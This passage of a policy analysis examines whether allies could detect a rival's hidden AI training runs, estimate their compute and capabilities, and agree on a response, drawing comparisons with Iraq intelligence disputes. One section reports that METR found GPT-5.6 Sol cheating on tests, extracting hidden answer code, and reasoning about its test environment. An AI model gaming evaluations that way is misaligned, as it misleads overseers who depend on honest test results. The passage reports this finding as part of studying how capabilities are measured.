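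Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. They rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image-recognition program found all the sites above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The test was small and used public images, so it doesn't establish what an intelligence agency could find with better ones. But Clymer's sites were not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could deliberately conceal even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

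Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But some other businesses, including cryptocurrency mines, also have a steady load. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. An outside government would also need the rival's electricity companies to hand over their records. Without them, it can look for transmission lines in satellite images, which show that a site uses a lot of power but not what for.

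Epoch AI estimates that its public database of data centres covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI works from public sources and concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. But the range is this wide even though its analysts have a much easier task than a spy agency looking for a secret site.

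### Suppliers, staff and intercepted messages

Large data centres take many people to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years. Suppliers of generators, chillers and other specialised parts also know what they delivered and where. In the United States, companies must apply for permits for backup generators, and the applications often give the generators' total capacity. A rival government has no reason to publish such documents for a secret site.

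Training a model also involves many specialists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors whom developers credited on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These totals probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these people could become an informant, although a state could restrict a secret project to a small group of vetted staff. That group would be smaller still if AI systems did more of the engineering.

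An electrician can report how much power a building uses but probably not what the chips are computing. An engineer on the project could say what the run is for and how large it is, but an intelligence service would have great difficulty checking the answer. Satellite images might confirm that the building exists without showing whether the engineer is telling the truth about what happens inside, as was the case with some of the buildings Curveball described.

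Intercepted messages between developers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers could be the best evidence, since an internal plan for a run might give its location, purpose and size. Agencies keep secret how often they obtain such messages. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the smallest site an agency could find through signals intelligence. An agency that obtained such a message would face the same dilemma over disclosure that Powell faced with his recordings.

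### Training or other work

The chips that train a model can also run a finished one to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference. A company may switch a data centre between the two. From outside, a data centre that serves millions of customers can look just like one that is training a secret model.

Even friendly observers of an undisguised American site have trouble working out who is using it. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips in Omaha but marks its guess that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses them as "speculative". It also notes that AI companies often rent capacity from other firms under secret contracts, so even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify the user.

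Power readings can help somewhat in telling training from inference, because the two can load the chips in different patterns. Baker and colleagues judge these readings too coarse to establish compliance with rules that allow some kinds of AI development and forbid others. Scher and Thiergart also think it would be difficult to classify a workload from power use alone if a state were trying to mislead the observer. They consider classification more feasible if investigators could examine the code for a time, which a government watching from outside cannot do.

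### Calculating the size of a run

If the chips are training a model, their output depends on four quantities:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time.

Operations per second means each chip's top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed used to train the model. The rest is lost when chips wait for data from one another or stop because of faults.

Take 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, a utilisation of 35 percent, and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying the four gives

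100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An outside analyst will not know these quantities exactly, so the next table gives a plausible range for three of them and holds chip speed fixed.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Days | 60 | 100 | 150 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

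None of the individual ranges is very wide. The number of chips varies by a factor of 4, the utilisation by 1.8 and the time by 2.5. But these factors multiply, so the highest total is 18 times the lowest.

The total reaches either end of the 18-fold range only if all three errors go the same way. If the errors are independent and each range covers the true value nine times in ten, the errors will often partly cancel. The total will then lie within about a six-fold range, from roughly 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 6.6 × 10²⁶, nine times in ten. But the errors may not be independent. An analyst who believes the rival is ambitious and competent may choose a high value for every uncertain input, much as American analysts repeatedly resolved doubts about Iraq in the same direction.

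Outsiders can estimate the number of chips better than any other input. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment in a satellite image, counts the units and their fans, and calculates how much heat they can remove. That gives the power available to the computers, which Epoch AI divides by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts on this basis, so 145 megawatts for the computers could run about 100,000 of them.

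Epoch AI calculates that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For 100,000 H100s, that range would be about 71,000 to 140,000. Epoch AI checked its model partly against cases it had adjusted the model to fit, so its errors on unfamiliar sites may be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because the building was far too small for that much power, but a smaller error would have been harder to notice.

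The calculation also depends on the type of chip, which the images do not show. Epoch AI expects the power capacity of Google's Omaha site to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 to 395 MW. It expects computing capacity to grow more than fourfold over the same period, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per watt. For American companies, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from estimates of what each company owned at the time. This method would work less well for a secret site with smuggled or domestically made chips.

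A chip's top speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and nearly twice as many with the less precise 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. An analyst who did not know which format the rival used would have to double the top of the range, making it about 36 times the bottom.

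Outsiders have even less evidence about utilisation and time. Utilisation depends on the developer's software and on how often the equipment fails, which only an insider or an intercepted document is likely to reveal. Infrared images may show when a site started operating, but the developer might have spent the first month on tests and used half the chips for something else. Company announcements are also unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with satellite images and found the two did not always match.

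How much precision a government needs depends on the limit it sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for international limits on training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Every total in the table is above 10²⁴, so the uncertainty would not matter if that were the limit. If the limit were 10²⁷, analysts with the same satellite images could reach opposite conclusions about whether the run exceeded it, because the central estimate is well below 10²⁷ and the high estimate is above it.

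### Several sites and several stages

Developers no longer need to keep all the chips for a training run in one place. Google trained early versions of Gemini across several data centres, and researchers have been reducing how much data the sites need to exchange. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s, with 5,000 at each of 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive, Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to break an agreement could afford it.

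An analyst would have to find the sites and also show that they were working on the same model. If the analyst found 8 of the 20 and assumed there were no others, the estimate would be 40 percent of the true figure. If the analyst found all 20 but also counted 8 similar sites that were serving customers, the estimate would be 40 percent too high, and photographs of the buildings can't correct either mistake.

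After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a large number of problems. Software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts can take most of the computing in this stage, and it is the same work as answering users' questions. So even an outside observer able to tell training from inference could mistake much of this stage for a commercial service. Developers can also generate the attempts at scattered sites, because the sites don't have to exchange data as constantly as in the first stage.

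It isn't obvious which computation to count, so allies with identical evidence can report different sizes for the same training run. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first stage and 1 × 10²⁶ in reinforcement learning, with four-fifths of the latter spent generating attempts and the rest adjusting the model. An ally that counts only the first stage will report 2 × 10²⁶. One that adds the adjustments will report 2.2 × 10²⁶, and one that counts everything will report 3 × 10²⁶. They would disagree until they compared definitions, even if none of them had made a mistake.

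The size of site that matters is also changing. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If both trends continued, a model that took 130 MW to train would take about 27 MW a year later and less than 6 MW the year after that. Meanwhile, the largest runs have been growing, and Epoch AI projected that the largest one could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s within two years. A rival would probably need sites that are easy to detect if it wanted to lead the world in AI, but it might not need them if it accepted being two years behind.

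### How this compares with Iraq's weapons

A data centre with 100,000 chips is easier to see than most of what the Americans believed Iraq was hiding. The biological laboratories Powell described were supposed to fit in lorries, and chemical shells could be in any bunker. Such a data centre is most like Iraq's nuclear programme, which the Canadian analysts thought would need too much equipment to hide. Failing to find one after a thorough search would be fairly good evidence that it did not exist. A cluster of 1,000 chips is more like the lorries, because failing to find one would prove little.

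Finding a rival's large data centre would settle less than finding a hidden hall of centrifuges or a mobile anthrax plant in Iraq would have. Either of those would have been strong evidence of a weapons programme, but a data centre that size has many lawful uses, and most governments with advanced industries want one.

Iraq also had dual-use equipment, but some of it carried signs of its purpose. The IAEA found such signs in the aluminium tubes and their paperwork. The chips in a secret training run may be identical to those that run a public chatbot, and may have been running one the week before. Investigators could not tell from the chips' shape or location which job they were doing, so they would need the software, its records or someone who had worked on it.

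Evidence of a training run also disappears sooner. UNMOVIC could still confirm the destruction of most of Iraq's missing biological bombs more than a decade later. When a training run ends, the developer can move the chips to other work, and the site's heat and power use may hardly change. The developer can also delete the records of the run and may be able to carry the finished model away on a portable drive, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The building and the sales records remain, but they show only that the rival could have trained such a model.

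Much of the useful evidence therefore has to be collected during the run, and allies may need longer than the run lasts to agree on what it means. A 100-day training run that began on the day the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 would have finished on 16 February 2003, eight days before the United States, Britain and Spain proposed their second resolution.

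## Judging what a rival's AI models can do

A government that knew exactly how many operations a rival's training run had used would still not know what the finished model could do. Developers get very different results from the same amount of computing, and the amount they need for a given result keeps falling.

### From compute to capability

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and a single capability score for each model, with higher scores indicating greater capability. Four entries show that the two are only loosely connected.

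| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but the two have nearly the same score. Epoch AI marks its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, Grok 4 would still have taken more than eight times as much as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of GPT-4's compute.

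An analyst who measured the compute in a rival's training run perfectly could still be far off about which of last year's models it would match, because the rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from one (no improvement) to fifty. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a developer could match it a year later with 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the central rate, 2 × 10²⁴ at the fastest, and 10²⁶ at the slowest.

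A newer model can be better than its predecessor despite a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Until 2024 most developers spent about 100 times as much on pre-training, the first stage, as on post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning described earlier. New post-training methods then let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the figure varies with the test. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. An analyst who ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by the size of their training runs would probably have put them in the wrong order.

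Post-training also needs good problems and data, which take time to design and don't show up in satellite images. Some of the data may come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model using an existing, usually stronger one, and so benefits from computing that someone else paid for. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller model's total, and there is no agreed answer.

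A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power its owner uses to run it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated cyberattacks and records how far each one gets as it uses more tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports runs with a limit of 100 million tokens. A government with plenty of chips could allow its model far more tokens, or run thousands of copies at once.

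Developers don't release every model they build. Epoch AI lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and has no score for it. A rival's secret military model would be missing from such lists.

### Testing a model directly

Access to the finished model removes many, but not all, of these doubts. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's help. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

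METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from how long the model itself can keep running.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests by exploiting faults in them or using prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate of the model's capabilities depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

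| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

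METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. Relying on prior expectations when the new evidence was ambiguous was sensible for a model from a co-operating company, but it would be riskier for a rival's secret model, because a government would most want to know whether that model had broken the trend.

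METR also noticed that the model reasoned about the test environment, and warned that if future models misbehaved less in tests, they might only have become better at avoiding detection. Analysts had the same difficulty in Iraq, where a search that found no weapons could mean either that there were none or that they were well hidden.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models lag

Governments can test many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can run these open-weight models on their own chips. Closed models, including most of the leading American ones, are available only through their developers. Several organisations have estimated how many months open-weight or Chinese models are behind the most capable models available.

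Epoch AI's estimate uses its general capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models.

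Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, by this measure, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. It had earlier estimated three months. A single number doesn't show differences in what models are good at, however. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

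The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a wider gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and weighted each field equally.

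DeepSeek's own results were more favorable. CAISI concluded that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier.

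The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had not published, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Developers can tune a model for public tests or train it on data that happens to contain the questions, but they can't easily do this with private tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost half. According to the post, outside companies may also host open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

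Neither CAISI nor DeepSeek is neutral, since CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, and DeepSeek wants customers. CAISI's figure is more convincing than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

AISI measured only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also asked them to attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four months older. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked cyber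 skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match two large recent advances in closed ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer version, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. So the gap may have started to widen again, though Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

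| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | Its own V4 with the frontier | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |

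These figures conflict less than they appear to. Epoch AI and AISI compared open models with closed ones, while CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released open-weight models and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI's four-month figure is also an average for general ability, while CAISI's eight-month figure is for one model on a particular set of tests.

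A lag in months also differs from a gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb (2026), shows this with another index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore both about three months behind and nine points behind, and the first description sounds much less serious.

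Even a careful test may not settle whether a model has a particular capability. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, on a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An official who wants to know which country is ahead would look at the averages, while one who has to defend a network might care more about the single success, because an attacker can keep trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what K3 could do against a well-protected company.

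All these tests covered models that the developers had released or were about to release, so the results give a lower limit on what a rival has. An ally that suspected a large secret programme could accept every figure in the table and remain just as worried.

### DeepSeek's costs and chips

DeepSeek has been the subject of disputes over cost and chips. It said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips at a cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated that cost as if it had rented the chips by the hour for the final training run, and left out earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, which briefly sent American share prices down because investors feared that China was catching up.

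The $5.6 million was the price of one final training run, but some people compared it with the total spending of American companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, while a single final run cost at most a few hundred million dollars. A laboratory can therefore be very expensive to operate even if one run has a low price.

The dispute over chips began on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. The Telegraph India carried the report as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, that DeepSeek had probably used distillation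 from American models, and that it would remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model. The official would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek did not comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances.

At that point nobody outside the government could check any of this. People who accepted the claim still disagreed about what to do. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought it showed the danger of selling China any AI chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling chips would discourage Chinese companies such as Huawei from developing their own.

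On 12 November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published technical evidence for part of the claim in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. How it arranges them depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training hardly changes some of these numbers, so traces of the original pattern survive in the published weights. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced the traces.

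Two versions of DeepSeek V4 and four models from three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips far too strongly for chance to explain. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had said which chips they used. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, a physical Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers DePue selected from the smaller V4 model, and an older H100 could not. DePue published his code and said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had confirmed the results. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

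The finding supports the official's claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but it does not confirm the rest of the official's account. A developer could create the initial numbers on one kind of chip and then train the model on another, though it would have little obvious reason to. The weights also do not show where the chips were. Some Chinese companies rent computing from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia is allowed to export Blackwells, according to *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026). In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported American officials' concern that Chinese companies were buying the chips through overseas subsidiaries. DeepSeek could therefore have used the chips without smuggling them into Inner Mongolia or breaking American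 law.

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips DeepSeek needed. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter (one the model uses at each step) per token of training data. An analyst can often learn both numbers for an open-weight model, then divide the total operations by the speed of each chip and the length of the run to get the number of chips. This method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. For V4 Pro, the best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. At about $70,000 each, the best estimate implies that the chips for the final run alone would cost $140 million to $175 million. Even if each chip and its cooling drew 3 kW, which is a high assumption, 2,500 chips would need 7.5 MW, less than the 10 MW a data centre must draw for satellites to find it reliably.

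Britain responded publicly to the new Chinese models by testing them. AISI included V4 Pro in its July comparison and worked with CAISI to examine Kimi K3. Both studies measured the models' capabilities but did not examine which chips were used to train them, so neither provided an independent check on the American claim about Blackwells.

DePue could examine DeepSeek's chips, and AISI and CAISI could test its models, only because the company had published the weights. If a rival kept a model secret, other governments would have neither kind of evidence and would have to estimate the model's abilities from whatever they knew about the training run.

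## Whether disputed AI estimates would divide a coalition

By early December 2026, no group of states had publicly agreed to enforce a limit on AI training. Governments had signed several statements about advanced AI, but no signatory had promised to stop a training run or to let other governments stop one. How allies would respond to a suspected secret run is therefore conjecture, although the disputes over Iraq and later rivals offer some evidence.

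### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In February 2026, 88 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Delhi Declaration on AI. Euractiv România's *88 de țări au semnat cel mai mare acord diplomatic din istorie* (2026) reports that twelve countries would not sign until the drafters specified that its guidelines were voluntary.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The 22 leaders who endorsed it included those of Germany, Canada and Australia. They asked UN members to consider a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they did not specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were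 not among the endorsers. At a meeting called by President Macron on 9 November, governments and seven AI companies backed independent assessments and better reporting of incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's announcement.

The closest thing to a coalition is the group that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. The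 signatories are protecting their own supplies and have not agreed to any limit on how large a model anyone may train.

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new forum would meet by November. Officials also discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not operating by mid-November. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump said at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

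Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to adopt an AI compact in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he has proposed, including human control and independent assessment of developers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", the Bush administration's phrase for its partners in the Iraq War. According to the article, American reservations and Chinese ambitions are likely to make agreement very difficult.

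### Two estimates of the same run

Suppose a coalition forbade training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, the level of two of the four proposed limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Two allies, Eastland and Westland, are watching a rival's run. Eastland's median estimate is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, meaning it thinks the run is equally likely to be above or below that figure. Westland's analysts think a second site is working on the same model, so they count twice as many chips and get 6 × 10²⁶. Each ally thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure is within a factor of three of its median.

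The errors in such an estimate multiply, so a lognormal distribution suits it. This means that the logarithm of the run's size follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, 80 percent of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

ln 3 / 1.28 ≈ 0.86.

On this logarithmic scale, the limit is ln(10/3), or 1.20, above Eastland's median. That is 1.40 standard deviations, which leaves 8 percent of the curve beyond the limit, so Eastland puts the chance of a breach at 8 percent. The limit is only ln(10/6), or 0.51, above Westland's median. That is 0.60 standard deviations, so Westland puts the chance at 28 percent.

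Both allies think the rival is probably keeping to the limit. Whether they split depends on the proposed action, because each action has its own threshold for joining, (K − A) / (πqL). In the table, the loss L from an unchecked breach is 100 and the loss A from letting the partner down is 10. All the figures are invented.

| Proposed action | Chance it works (q) | Cost of joining (K) | How pivotal the ally is (π) | Joining threshold | Eastland (8%) | Westland (28%) |
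|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on the data centre | 0.8 | 70 | 1 | 75% | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sabotage by hackers | 0.8 | 30 | 1 | 25% | Refuses | Joins |
| Chip sanctions that need every ally | 0.4 | 12 | 1 | 5% | Joins | Joins |
| Chip sanctions that work almost as well without the ally | 0.4 | 12 | 0.25 | 20% | Refuses | Joins |

The allies agree about the air strike and about sanctions that require them both, even though their estimates still differ just as much. They split over sabotage. If they shared their evidence and each came to think it 50 percent likely that the second site was part of the run, both would put the chance of a breach at 18 percent. Both would then refuse to take part in the sabotage, which would end the split.

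More precise estimates can help even if the allies never agree about the second site. If each ally narrowed its range to a factor of 1.5 either way, Eastland's estimate of the chance of a breach would fall below 0.1 percent and Westland's to 5 percent, so neither would support sabotage. If the ranges were a factor of five either way, those estimates would rise to 17 and 34 percent. When the median estimate is below the limit, knowing less about a run makes a breach look more likely. A rival that keeps to the limit but hides its data centres may therefore alarm its opponents, much as Iraq did when it obstructed inspectors.

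A lower limit would settle whether there had been a breach, but the allies could still disagree about whether the run was dangerous. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and both allies would be practically certain that the rival's run exceeded that limit. But by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about twice that much compute to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so Eastland could accept that the rival had broken the rule and still ask why it mattered.

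### Why a split might be likelier than over Iraq

Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous models, and give this as a reason for a low limit. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company suggested measuring this partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A developer can calculate this score for its own model, but another government can't without access to the model.

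The rules for Iraq were clearer, such as the 150-kilometre limit on missile range. Once experts found that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded this limit, the argument about its legality was largely over. The allies still drew different conclusions from the missile's destruction. A clear limit on AI training would therefore settle only part of a dispute. Without one, allies would argue about both whether the rival had done anything wrong and what to do about it.

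Leaders also start from very different views of the danger. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, while Trump had called the technology "almost completely good" earlier that month. In 2003 the United States was the most alarmed of the major allies and could invade Iraq without the others. With a coalition to limit AI, the United States might be the one refusing to join. Its refusal would probably matter more than France's did, because American companies and chips are so important to the industry.

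The shortage of time is a stronger argument. In 2003 France and Germany could ask for more inspections without feeling that they were giving anything up, because inspectors were in Iraq and missiles were being destroyed. An ally that asks for another month during a 100-day training run uses up almost a third of the time available to stop it. Allies had years to examine the evidence about Russia's 9M729 missile, and they agreed. But more time helps only if the allies disagree about the facts. Schröder and Chrétien had taken their positions before Washington published its main evidence, and another year of study would probably not have changed them. Some responses, such as sanctions, are possible after a run has finished, though they would not take the model away.

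Allies would have unequal access to the evidence, which would make suspicion easier. The American official who accused DeepSeek of using banned chips would not say how the government knew. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would lead the coalition and could each verify compliance independently, while smaller members would probably depend on one of them for much of their information. But sharing all the evidence would not guarantee unity. Before the Iraq war, Canadian and American analysts saw largely the same reports and reached different conclusions, and Germany refused to fight even though it had better access to Curveball than Washington did.

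The leading state might also profit from restraining its rival. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, as saying that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had just tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent may have been sincere, but holding China back for security reasons also protects American companies from competition. An ally could reasonably wonder whether Washington would call a large Chinese training run dangerous regardless of the evidence.

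In the earlier example of trust, a report from a trusted partner had a likelihood ratio of 3, while the same report from a partner that might make it regardless of the truth had a ratio of 1.46. If an ally initially puts the chance of a breach at 14 percent, the report raises its estimate to 33 percent if it trusts the partner and to 19 percent if it does not. An ally with a threshold of 25 percent for joining would therefore join only if it trusted the partner.

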